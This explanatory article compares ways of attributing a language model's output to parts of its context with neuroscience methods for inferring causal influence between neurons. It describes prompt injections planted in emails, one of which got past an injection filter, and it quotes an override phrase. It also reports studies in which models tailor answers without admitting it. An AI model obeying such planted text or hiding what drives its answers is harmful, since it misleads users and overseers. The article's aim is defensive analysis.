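# Tracing which parts of the context cause a language model's behavior

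## What does it mean for part of the context to cause an output?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces an output, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, documents fetched by a search, the results of software tools, and the model's own earlier words. Any of these can change the output, but the output alone seldom shows which of them did. Context attribution is the attempt to identify them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as how removing parts of a prompt changes a model's output. Investigators often work with segments, which are sentences, passages, messages or tool results that they treat as single units.

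The problem is most pressing for agents, which are models that call tools to do tasks such as sending mail, editing files or moving money. An agent has to read text that strangers wrote, and some of that text may change what the agent does.

### From text to a prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum, which in words is:

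new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head gives that token and every earlier one an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current token's stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention this way and notes that added information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Researchers disagree about whether a large attention weight means that the token influenced the output.

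After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence or tool command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

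Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the entire context, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. A line in the middle of a long inbox can influence the next token only if attention heads carry information from that line to the final position, either directly or through tokens in between.

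### Three kinds of manipulation

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content that the model reads while working for the user. For example, a stranger's email might tell an assistant that manages the user's email to forward the user's passport number, and the assistant does it. In knowledge corruption, the attacker plants false statements, which need not be instructions. An email might give the wrong bank account number for a real supplier, which the assistant then copies into a payment form. Hidden conditioning doesn't require instructions or false statements, and perhaps not even an attacker. Years of political newsletters in the inbox might slant the assistant's summary of a news story, though the assistant never mentions them when it explains its reasons.

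The passport case is adapted from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents against injection. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests for hidden conditioning. Its experiments gave 15 models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with Slack messages, emails or browser history that revealed the user's leanings. When an answer followed those leanings, the model's written reasoning often contained no admission of a decision to tailor it.

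### Change one segment, keep the rest

A segment's resemblance to an output is weak evidence that the segment caused it. If the user asks for help with a visa form, and an email in the inbox also concerns visas, an assistant that looks up the passport number may be responding to either. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association means observing which things occur together. Intervention means changing something and observing what follows. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one past occasion if something had been different.

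Most of this research defines causal influence in terms of intervention. The investigator changes one segment of the context, keeps the rest the same, runs the model again and compares the outputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding mistake. When asked to explain a script, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named max and min. When the researchers renamed them a and b and left the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The researchers could therefore establish that the names were a cause of the mistake without looking inside the model.

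The simplest change is deletion. Let C be the context, X one segment of it and Y an output. The leave-one-out effect of X on Y is

log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

which is the drop in the log-probability of the output when X goes and everything else stays. A positive value means that X made Y more likely, and a negative value that X made it less likely. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this formula to guard agents, and they are explicit that "causal" means no more here than the effect of removal.

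Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarize today's unread mail, and one message contains the planted line about the passport. The assistant is about to forward the passport number. The probabilities below are invented.

| Context | Probability of forwarding | Effect of the missing segment |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.90 | |
| Without the planted line | 0.02 | 3.81 nats |
| Without the user's request | 0.85 | 0.06 nats |

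Scores are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. The planted line scores ln(0.90/0.02) = 3.81, so its presence makes forwarding 45 times as likely. The user's request, which the assistant is supposed to be serving, scores ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06, so its presence makes forwarding only about 1.06 times as likely.

Each score applies to only one output. For the summary the user wanted, the request would presumably score high and the planted line low. Because the score is logarithmic, it measures ratios, so a segment that raises the probability of a rare action from 0.0001 to 0.0045 scores the same 3.81 nats, though the action stays rare. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, instead uses the plain drop in probability, which in the email case is 0.88 for the line and 0.05 for the request. Long outputs also accumulate larger differences in log-probability than short ones, so Kim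 and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the output.

Deletion is also only one way to change a segment, and sometimes a poor one. According to the Bau Lab page, it can leave unnatural text, on which the model may behave unusually. It can also test something other than what was intended. In the bank account case, deleting the email shows what the assistant does with no number, whereas swapping in the correct number shows what it does with a true one. *Cited but Unused* (2026) encountered a similar problem when testing whether a claim came from a retrieved passage or from what the model had learned in training. Leave-one-out scores barely separated the two, reaching between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the paper, this is probably because removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, without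 forcing a choice between them.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Barez and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency for components inside a model, and the definitions also apply to segments of the context. A segment is necessary for an output if removing it makes the output disappear, and sufficient if the output occurs with that segment alone. In the email example, the planted line is nearly necessary, since forwarding falls to 0.02 without it. The table does not show that the line is sufficient. Forwarding stays at 0.85 without the user's request, but the standing instructions and all the other emails are still there. To test sufficiency, the investigator would have to put the line in an otherwise empty context and check whether the assistant still forwards the number.

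Part of the context can belong to a set that is sufficient for an output without being necessary itself. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example of a crash in a scene with many obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash by themselves, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 changes nothing, because obstacle 1 still produces the crash together with 5 and 6, but removing both 1 and 3 prevents it. Two planted emails with the same instruction would be redundant causes in the same way. A leave-one-out test would score both near zero, which is a serious weakness of removing one thing at a time.

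Necessity and sufficiency become matters of degree when they are expressed as probabilities. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) computes both. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying the cause would bring about the outcome, given that neither occurred. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a roughly similar pair of measures for agents, scoring each step by the effect of adding it as the work unfolds and by the effect of removing it from the full record.

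### Direct and total effects

Agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. Suppose that the assistant reads the planted line, writes a note that the passport number must be sent, and then issues the command. The line's total effect includes its influence through the note. To measure it, the investigator removes the line and lets the model write its reasoning again. The direct effect is the change that results from removing the line but keeping the note. In that case, the probability of forwarding might fall only from 0.90 to 0.80 (again an invented figure). That would be a direct effect of 0.12 nats, against a total effect of 3.81, and anyone who measured only the direct effect would conclude that the line had little influence.

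Kim and colleagues ran into this problem. If they cleaned the injected text but left the reasoning it had shaped, the model could issue the malicious command again, so they blank out the reasoning too. In contrast, He and colleagues deliberately hold the earlier history fixed. They replay a step with the outside content weakened, because restarting the whole run would let small differences in planning accumulate until it was impossible to tell what had changed the action. Both choices are defensible, but interpreting a score requires knowing which one was made.

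### Wording and effect

The wording of a segment is poor evidence of its influence. An injection from He et al. contains no suspicious phrase. It describes a routine "post-onboarding protocol" under which someone must gather the messages from all Slack channels and send them to an outside address for an audit. It got past PromptArmor, a filter meant to catch injections. Conversely, a security newsletter that quotes "ignore all previous instructions" as a warning looks like an attack but may have no effect on the output. A passage can also contain the model's answer without having caused it, if the model would have given the same answer from its training.

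### One output or an average tendency

The probabilities in the email example describe what happens over many runs. After an incident, an investigator has only one run, in which the number was sent. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that interventions do not establish what caused the output in a single run, because each new run draws new random numbers to pick its tokens.

Sometimes the averages are still nearly enough to tell whether part of the context was necessary in a given run. Out of 100 runs with the planted line, 90 forward the number. Without the line, only 2 of the same 100 runs would have forwarded it, so the line was necessary in at least 88 of the 90. But without the user's request, 85 of the 100 would have forwarded it. Depending on which 85 those are, the request could have been necessary in as few as 5 of the 90 or as many as 15, and more sampling would not narrow that range.

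Narrowing down what a model would have written under a different context requires an assumption about how chance enters the sampling. Ravfogel and colleagues treat sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total, which reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities exactly. They work out which random numbers fit the observed text, then edit the model and generate the text again with those numbers held fixed. The same logic applies to editing the context. They acknowledge that another mechanism could match every probability and still give different counterfactuals.

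### Why not ask the model?

A model computes its explanation of an action from the same context as the action itself. If the planted line is still in that context, it can shape the explanation too. He et al. reject self-explanation as a defense because a compromised agent can produce a justification that makes the malicious action sound sensible.

Even without an attacker, a model's reasoning trace is a weak record of what caused its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning traces mentioned them. In tests by Gema and colleagues, all 15 models less often recorded the decision to tailor an answer when the user's preference appeared in a tool result than when it appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.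 This is a problem for agents because much of their context comes from tool results.

Two studies give reason to doubt that better questions would bring out inside knowledge that models have of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 model configurations to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. Their predictions correlated with actual behavior at just 0.04 when they saw a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. This study tested forecasts rather than explanations of a past output, so it is only indirect evidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is more relevant. It re-examined a study in which models seemed to report whether a stored fact (the capital of France is Paris) or a false statement in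 the context (it is Rome) was dominant internally. A simple classifier that received only the two names, without access to the model's later layers, matched or beat the models' reports.

The evidence on self-reports is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often lack direct access to what drives their judgments, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. A self-report can still be correct, and it can suggest which segment to test first. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior, and graded every prediction by making the edit and running the model. The predictions improved a good deal, though a different model trained on the same data did just as well.

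## How do neuroscientists infer which neurons influence which?

Neuroscientists can't rerun a brain from the same state with one thing changed, the way an investigator can rerun a language model with one sentence removed. They also usually record only a small fraction of the brain's neurons. In much of their work on causation, they try to get around these two limits with better statistics or better ways of intervening on neural activity.

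A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes reach other neurons through junctions called synapses and make the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition).

### Wiring, correlation and influence

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between neurons, and a connectome is a full map of it. Biologists mapped the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in the mid-1980s, but it is still unclear what most of its connections do, as Biswas and Shlizerman (2021) note in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*. Two neurons may influence each other along several parallel pathways, and chemicals in the brain can reconfigure the synapses.

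Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two units, which may be neurons, electrodes or whole brain regions. It does not show whether one influences the other. Effective connectivity is the directed causal influence of one unit on another. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the change in one neuron's probability of firing caused by an extra spike in another neuron. This is the total effect, including influence that travels through neurons in between, so two neurons can have effective connectivity without a synapse between them.

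### Does the past of X help to predict Y?

The simplest measure of functional connectivity is the correlation coefficient:

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / √(var(X) · var(Y))

The correlation between the activity of two neurons, X and Y, is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether X drives Y or Y drives X. A third neuron that drives both will also produce a correlation. Partial correlation removes what X and Y share with the other recorded neurons. It equals −γ(X,Y) / √(γ(X,X) · γ(Y,Y)), where γ denotes the entries of the inverse covariance matrix. This accounts for a third neuron that drives both only if that neuron was recorded.

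Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger devised for economic data, adds direction by using time. The analyst predicts Y twice, once from a weighted sum of Y's own past values and once from the past values of both Y and X. If the second prediction is better, X "Granger-causes" Y. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, give the measure as a logarithm:

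GC(X→Y) = ln(error variance using Y's past / error variance using Y's past and X's past)

A value of zero means that X's past added nothing. Transfer entropy applies the same idea to uncertainty in general, without assuming that the relationship is linear:

TE(X→Y) = H(Y | Y's past) − H(Y | Y's past and X's past)

H is Shannon entropy, which quantifies how unpredictable something is. The two measures are equivalent for signals with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, according to *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2017).

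Both measures are about prediction, and a hidden common input can make X an excellent predictor of a Y that it doesn't affect. Suppose that a neuron Z, which nobody records, drives X after one time step and Y after two. X and Y have no connection at all. Bastos and Schoffelen simulated this arrangement and got a strong Granger influence from X to Y. An invented version is simple enough to work out by hand. Let Z vary at random from step to step with variance 1, and let X and Y each have independent noise of variance 0.25:

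X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise

The previous value of X contains Z(t−2), which is exactly the signal about to arrive at Y.

| Used to predict Y | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Y's past | 1.25 |
| Y's past and X's past | 0.45 |
| Y's past and Z's past | 0.25 |
| Y's past, X's past and Z's past | 0.25 |

The Granger causality from X to Y is ln(1.25/0.45) = 1.02, and the transfer entropy is half that, 0.51 nats. Both are zero from Y to X, because X has already responded by the time Z's signal reaches Y. X does not influence Y, although these values look like evidence of a one-way influence. X appears nowhere in Y's equation, so if an experimenter clamps X, holding it at a fixed value, Y carries on exactly as before. For the same reason, raising X by 1 would not raise Y by 0.8, even though the best prediction of Y is 0.8 times the last value of X.

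More data would only make the wrong answer more precise. Recording Z would solve the problem, as the last two rows of the table show. Bastos and Schoffelen write that the only guaranteed way to avoid this error is to measure the units that might supply the common input, which in a mammal's brain could be almost anywhere.

Measurement noise, like hidden inputs, can mislead these methods. Bastos and Schoffelen also simulated two units that influenced each other equally, then added measurement noise to one. The unit with the clean signal then appeared to dominate, because a noisy signal is a worse predictor. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) adds a timing problem. It measures blood oxygen, which peaks three to six seconds after neurons fire, and the delay differs between regions. If the driven region has the faster blood response, the inferred direction of influence can be reversed.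 Bielczyk and colleagues mention one analysis in which the apparent causal hubs were mostly major arteries and veins, although in another the inferred links agreed with magnetic recordings of brain activity.

### Comparing whole models

Dynamic causal modeling, which Friston and colleagues developed for brain imaging, starts from explicit hypotheses. The researcher draws up several possible patterns of coupling among a few regions. Each becomes a set of equations for the activity in the regions, and a further set describes how that activity produces the scanner's signal. In the original version, the equation for the regions is

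rate of change of z = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …) z + Cu

Here z is the activity of the regions and u the experimental inputs, such as pictures shown to a volunteer. A holds the fixed couplings between regions, each B describes how one input alters those couplings, and C describes which regions the inputs drive directly. Software fits every candidate model to the data and estimates its evidence, a score that rises with accuracy and falls with complexity, so an extra connection raises the score only if the better fit outweighs the added complexity.

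The selected model is only the best of those the researchers included. In the Z example, a comparison between "X drives Y" and "Y drives X" would presumably favor the first, even though both are false. Adding Z is awkward because the original method for fMRI can't compare models with different sets of regions, and it requires a lot of computation for more than a handful of regions. Later versions allow larger networks and some hidden activity.

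Bielczyk and colleagues also describe a well-known benchmark in which Smith and colleagues generated artificial fMRI data from networks with known connections. Most inference methods did little or no better than chance, even though the networks were sparse and the noise was low. The benchmark couldn't fairly test dynamic causal modeling, because the data came from that method's equations.

### Why recording every neuron may not be enough

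In strongly recurrent networks, neurons feed back on one another and their activities become highly correlated. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) describes Das and Fiete's finding that inferring connections from activity in these networks gives biased results however much data there is, even with access to every neuron.

The bias in these inferences typically adds connections that don't exist. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes them to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the statistical model that the analyst fits. The model can correctly leave two correlated neurons unconnected only if it accounts for their correlation through the other neurons. Because no model of a real brain has exactly the right equations, some correlation is left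 over, and the fitted model accounts for it with a spurious direct connection.

This matters more in strongly recurrent networks, and there is evidence that real brains are strongly recurrent. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* fitted a network model to recordings, and the model needed a recurrence strength of about 0.82 to reproduce how widely the correlations between neurons varied. With a strength of 0.1, the model could match the average correlation but not the spread.

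Das and Fiete suggest briefly suppressing the network and recording it while it is far from equilibrium. They consider this better than running sophisticated inference algorithms on equilibrium data, in a passage quoted in Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020). Since suppressing the network is a mild form of intervention, their suggestion implies that passive recording has limits.

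A separate problem is that a model can be non-identifiable, meaning that different values of its parameters predict exactly the same data. For example, two unconnected neurons might respond equally to a stimulus while an unseen source makes both fluctuate together, and each might also have private noise of the same size as the shared fluctuation. In a second account, there is no unseen source. Instead, the second neuron copies half of the first neuron's activity and responds directly to the stimulus only half as strongly. With the right amounts of private noise, the two accounts predict identical averages, variances and correlations, so no amount of passive recording can distinguish them. Stimulating the first neuron would, because it would affect the second neuron only in the second account.

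In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) found that, under this kind of ambiguity, common fitting methods consistently overstate the coupling between neurons and understate their response to stimuli. The errors appeared substantial in recordings from monkey visual cortex and rat auditory cortex. This casts doubt on an older finding that neurons respond mainly to other neurons and only weakly to the outside world, because the fitting method alone could have produced that result.

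The method that fixed the errors first determines which couplings and stimulus responses are zero, and then estimates only the rest. Adding a term for unseen activity didn't fix the errors, and neither did methods that merely favor sparse solutions. The successful method depends on identifying the zeros accurately and on the real couplings being sparse.

Models of motor cortex have a similar ambiguity. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, a network with no recurrent connections reproduced the recorded activity about as well as one with strong recurrent connections, as long as the researchers adjusted the external inputs accordingly.

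### Stimulation and its side effects

The direct way to settle whether brain activity causes an effect is to interfere with it. Motor cortex is always active during movement, but Bielczyk and colleagues argue that only interventions can confirm that the activity causes the movement. Their examples are studies of lesions, where part of the brain is damaged, and magnetic pulses sent through the skull.

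Optogenetics allows finer control, because researchers can genetically modify chosen neurons to make light-sensitive proteins, then switch those neurons on with light. In widefield optogenetics, however, the light falls on many neurons at once, and any of them may have caused what happens next. Lepperød and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated neurons, A, B and C. A and B both respond to each flash, but only B drives C. The flash is a hidden common input that makes A and B fire together, so C tends to fire after A as well, and both ordinary regression and the standard correlation method wrongly indicate a connection from A to C.

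Stimulating one neuron at a time avoids this, but it is technically hard and yields few cells. Lepperød and colleagues therefore turned to instrumental variables, a technique that economists use when they can't run a controlled experiment. Let X be the activity of the neuron under study, Y that of its possible target, and U everything else that affects Y:

Y = βX + U

The aim is to find β, the causal effect of X on Y. Ordinary regression gets it wrong if X and U are correlated, as they usually are in a brain. Now suppose there is an instrument S, a source of randomness that pushes X around and has nothing to do with U. Taking the covariance of each side with S gives cov(S, Y) = β cov(S, X) + cov(S, U). The last term is zero, so

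β = cov(S, Y) / cov(S, X)

For an instrument that is either on or off, this equals the change in Y between the two conditions divided by the change in X. Suppose a pulse raises X's chance of firing from 0.2 to 0.3 and Y's from 0.10 to 0.15 (the figures for Y are invented). The pulse raises Y's chance of firing by only 0.05, but it adds only a tenth of a spike to X on average. The effect of a whole spike is therefore 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, ten times the raw change in Y.

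The estimate depends on several assumptions. S must affect X, and it may affect Y only through X. S and Y must have no common cause. The effect must also be linear, or at least either be the same on every trial or never have its direction reversed by the instrument. A widefield flash fails as an instrument because it also reaches Y through the other neurons it excites.

Lepperød and colleagues used the refractory period as a substitute. This is the interval of roughly 1 to 4 milliseconds after a spike during which a neuron can hardly fire again. Some flashes arrive just after A has spiked, when A can hardly respond but the rest of the network responds as usual. If A's exact spike timing is close to random, whether A was refractory can serve as the instrument, and comparing those flashes with the others isolates A's contribution to C.

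The timing isn't perfectly random, since the overall state of the network affects both when A fires and how active C is. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the activity just before each response, which economists call difference in differences. In the three-neuron simulation, the combined method correctly found an influence from B to C and almost none from A to C.

In simulated networks of 200 neurons, the method needed about a million stimulation trials to converge, or about 14 hours of continuous flashing at the simulated rate of roughly one trial every 50 milliseconds. Errors also grew as the light reached a larger share of the neurons, and Lepperød and colleagues don't recommend the method for densely stimulated mammalian cortex. They tested it only in simulation because they knew of no clean recordings for which the true connections were also available.

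### The wiring diagram as a prior

The shortage of data becomes severe when the goal is to map a whole brain. A fruit fly has more than 100,000 neurons, and therefore over ten billion ordered pairs in which one neuron might influence another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating all of these influences, together called the effectome. Experimenters would make neurons light-sensitive, stimulate them with lasers that flicker randomly and independently of one another, and record the stimulated neurons.

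Pospisil and colleagues' main addition is to use the connectome, the fly's wiring diagram, to set expectations before seeing any data. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs in the fly have a synapse between them, so nearly all direct influences should be zero. For each pair, they set a prior, a probability distribution over the possible strengths of influence. Its center is proportional to the number of synapses, positive for excitatory ones and negative for inhibitory ones. Where there are no synapses, the prior is centered on zero and narrow, but wide enough that sufficient data can move the estimate away from zero if the connectome missed a connection.

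In a simulation with 121,327 neurons, the plain instrumental estimate was right on average, but noise from the vast number of zero connections made it too inaccurate to be useful. Adding a prior based on the wiring diagram reduced the error by at least a factor of ten, even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the diagram. Nobody can yet stimulate and record every fly neuron independently, so the researchers would start with the small circuits that, according to the connectome, should dominate the brain's activity. They use structural connectivity as evidence about effective connectivity, but they expect real influences to depend on the state of the animal's nervous system as well as its wiring.

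### Influence that changes within a decision

An experiment on mice supports that expectation. In *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* (2026), Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues stimulated single neurons while mice made choices in a virtual T-shaped maze. Towers appeared on the left and right as the mice ran, and turning toward the side with more towers earned a reward. The stimulated neurons were in retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in this task, and the data came from nine mice across 20 sessions.

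In each session, the experimenters selected 45 neurons and assigned each a fixed moment in the run for stimulation. A laser stimulated one neuron at a time for a quarter of a second, while a microscope measured the fluorescence of the others as a sign of their activity. On randomly chosen comparison runs, the laser stimulated nothing at that moment. The experimenters calculated the effect on another neuron as the difference in its activity between the two kinds of run, divided by the standard deviation of its responses.

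The effect was too small to measure reliably for a typical pair, so the team averaged over many pairs, mostly 100 to 250 micrometers apart. They also stimulated the same neurons while the mouse sat in front of a dark screen. The table gives the change in average influence relative to this dark-screen baseline.

| Time of stimulation | Runs ending in a turn toward the recorded side of the brain | Runs ending in a turn toward the other side |
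|---|---|---|
| 1 second into the maze | −0.013 | +0.031 |
| 1.8 seconds | +0.026 | +0.037 |
| 3 to 4 seconds, at the turn | about 0 | about 0 |

These numbers are small compared with the stimulated neurons' own responses, which averaged 0.48 on the same scale. But on runs toward the recorded side, the effect shifted from inhibitory to excitatory in less than a second, far too quickly for new connections to explain. The stimulated neurons responded equally well throughout, so the change was in how the signal spread to other cells.

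Ioffe and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small simulated network with an inhibitory neuron close to its firing threshold. Some stimulation works by reducing that neuron's firing. If the decision under way has already left the neuron almost silent, its firing can't fall much further, so the same stimulation has a different effect on the rest of the circuit.

The averages could hide strong effects in a few pairs of neurons. The mice also made too few mistakes for the team to separate the effect of the towers from that of the choice. Even so, the experiment suggests that one neuron's influence on another depends on what the brain is doing at the time. The team warns against assuming that measurements from one condition hold in another, or even from one phase of a trial to the next.

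### What passive recording can still achieve

Some recent work is more encouraging about observation alone. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, showed mathematically that fast fluctuations carry information about direct connections. A signal that crosses one synapse leaves a quick peak in the correlation between two neurons, while signals that cross several leave slower ones. At high enough frequencies, in a large network, only the direct connections matter:

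C(i,j) ≈ V(i,j) C(j,j) + C(i,i) V(j,i)*

C(i,j) is the correlation between neurons i and j at a given frequency, V(i,j) is the direct influence of j on i, V(j,i) is the direct influence of i on j, and the star marks a complex conjugate. Everything except V can be measured from the two neurons themselves. A hidden neuron that drives both acts through two synapses, so its contribution fades at high frequencies. In a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, Wakhloo and Mizera reconstructed connections using 5.6 hours of activity from 200 of the neurons.

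The theory assumes that the network is in a steady state, with no large groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. It also needs very precise measurements of fast correlations, and so far it has been demonstrated only in simulations.

The strongest evidence for observational methods comes from living animals. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) recorded from two monkeys sitting quietly in the dark, using 96 electrodes in a 4-by-4-millimeter patch of prefrontal cortex. From those recordings they predicted which electrodes would register a change when they stimulated through another electrode. Then they applied a weak current through single electrodes for 120 milliseconds and compared activity before and after. They ran seven sessions with each monkey.

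The researchers made their predictions with convergent cross-mapping, which in a sense runs Granger's test in reverse. If X drives Y, then Y's recent history should contain traces of X, so the analyst tries to reconstruct X from Y. Success suggests that X drives Y. In both monkeys, stimulation had larger effects at the electrodes that the researchers had predicted from the resting data. This relationship held after they removed the effect of distance, a necessary check because nearby electrodes might respond more anyway.

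In the same test, neither transfer entropy nor any of four versions of Granger causality predicted the effects consistently in both animals. Plain Granger causality had some success in simulated networks, where its estimates correlated with the effects of stimulation at 0.32, compared with 0.50 for cross-mapping.

A correlation of 0.50 is useful for choosing where to stimulate, but the prediction for any particular pair can still be far off. The simulations also showed that cross-mapping worked despite common input until the shared noise was stronger than the signal. But that noise reached all its targets at the same moment, so the simulations didn't test cases where a hidden driver reaches X before Y. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues leave open whether predictions from a resting brain would hold while the animal performs a task, and the rapid shifts in the mouse experiment are a reason to doubt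 it.

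## Which of these methods carry over to a language model?

Neuroscientists are limited by incomplete recordings and by trials they can't repeat. Neither limit applies to someone who has a language model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine all of the model's calculations.

| | Living brain | Language model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| What can be recorded | Usually a small sample of neurons, or an indirect signal such as blood oxygen | Every activation, and the probability of every possible next token |
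| Whether the same trial can be replayed | No, because the brain's state has changed by the next trial | Yes, with the same text and the same random numbers |
| How precisely one unit can be perturbed | Single neurons, slowly and a few at a time | Any word, activation or weight, alone or in combination |
| What plays the part of time | Clock time, blurred by measurement delays | The order of the tokens and the order of the layers |
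| Which confounders remain | Unrecorded common input, noise, the animal's changing state | None within a fully recorded run; across prompts, segments that tend to occur together |
| What can still mislead an intervention | Redundancy, compensation, unnatural states | Redundancy, compensation, unnatural text or activations |

*Heads or Tails* (2025) points out that a language model becomes a deterministic function once the random numbers that pick its tokens are part of the input. Reusing those numbers with the same context therefore replays the run. Changing a single weight in a language model takes a line of code, whereas *Connectomes*, a review of research on neural wiring diagrams, describes manipulating individual synapses at scale in a living animal as still "aspirational".

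Neuroscientists use instrumental variables to make up for imprecise stimulation, and dynamic causal modeling to guess at the equations that govern brain activity. Neither method is necessary for a language model, because we can intervene on it precisely and already know its equations.

Hidden common input also stops being the main obstacle, because investigators can record the activity of an earlier head that drives two later ones. Amblard and Michel (2010), in *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs*, stress that Granger causality holds only relative to the observed signals, and in a language model investigators can observe all of them. More importantly, they can test for causes by changing the text instead of relying on prediction. The next-token probabilities depend only on the weights and the preceding text, so they are the same whether the text arose naturally or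 an investigator wrote it.

The problem can return when access is limited. A company that offers its model only as an online service may add instructions that outsiders can't see, and someone who has only logs of old conversations can't rerun them.

### Misleading lesions

Even with full access, removing one thing at a time can give the wrong answer. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons that had learned to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They silenced each neuron and cut each connection in turn. Of all the cuts, the one to neuron 0's connection to itself did the most harm. Yet silencing neuron 0, which removes that connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

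Neuron 0 stood for "no action". One input excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that connection, neuron 0 was more active than the neurons for the other actions, so the player froze. Removing the input as well restored the score, because neuron 0 no longer received the excitation that the connection had counteracted. Neuroscientists have seen the same effect in animals and people, where a second lesion sometimes reverses the damage from a first.

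A context can have this structure too. Suppose the operator's instructions tell the email assistant never to obey requests in emails, and this warning stops it from following the planted line about the passport. Deleting only the planted line changes nothing, because the assistant already wasn't going to forward the passport number. Deleting only the warning makes it forward the number. If both are deleted, it doesn't forward the number.

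Fakhar and Hilgetag's remedy was the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. They removed neurons in many random combinations, measured how much each neuron added to the score when it joined the ones still working, and averaged the results. Neuron 0, which had seemed unimportant when lesioned alone, ranked first. However, the method needs many runs. A network of N units has 2^N possible combinations, too many to test them all, so the researchers sampled 1,000 random orderings.

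Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Its 256 "experts" are blocks that each process only some of the tokens. The model solved about 65% of a set of school math problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by only 14%, and removing a single important one did about as much damage. The researchers suggest that many experts are redundant or that the remaining ones compensate. The weights stayed fixed, so any compensation happened without learning.

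Perturbations can also be unnatural. Adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that would never occur by itself, according to the review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*. Similarly, deleting a sentence can leave an odd prompt.

### Transfer entropy and the leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect has almost the same formula as transfer entropy. Entropy is the average of −log p, so transfer entropy, which is a difference between two entropies, is also an average of differences between logarithms:

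TE(X→Y) = average of [log p(y | past, x) − log p(y | past)]

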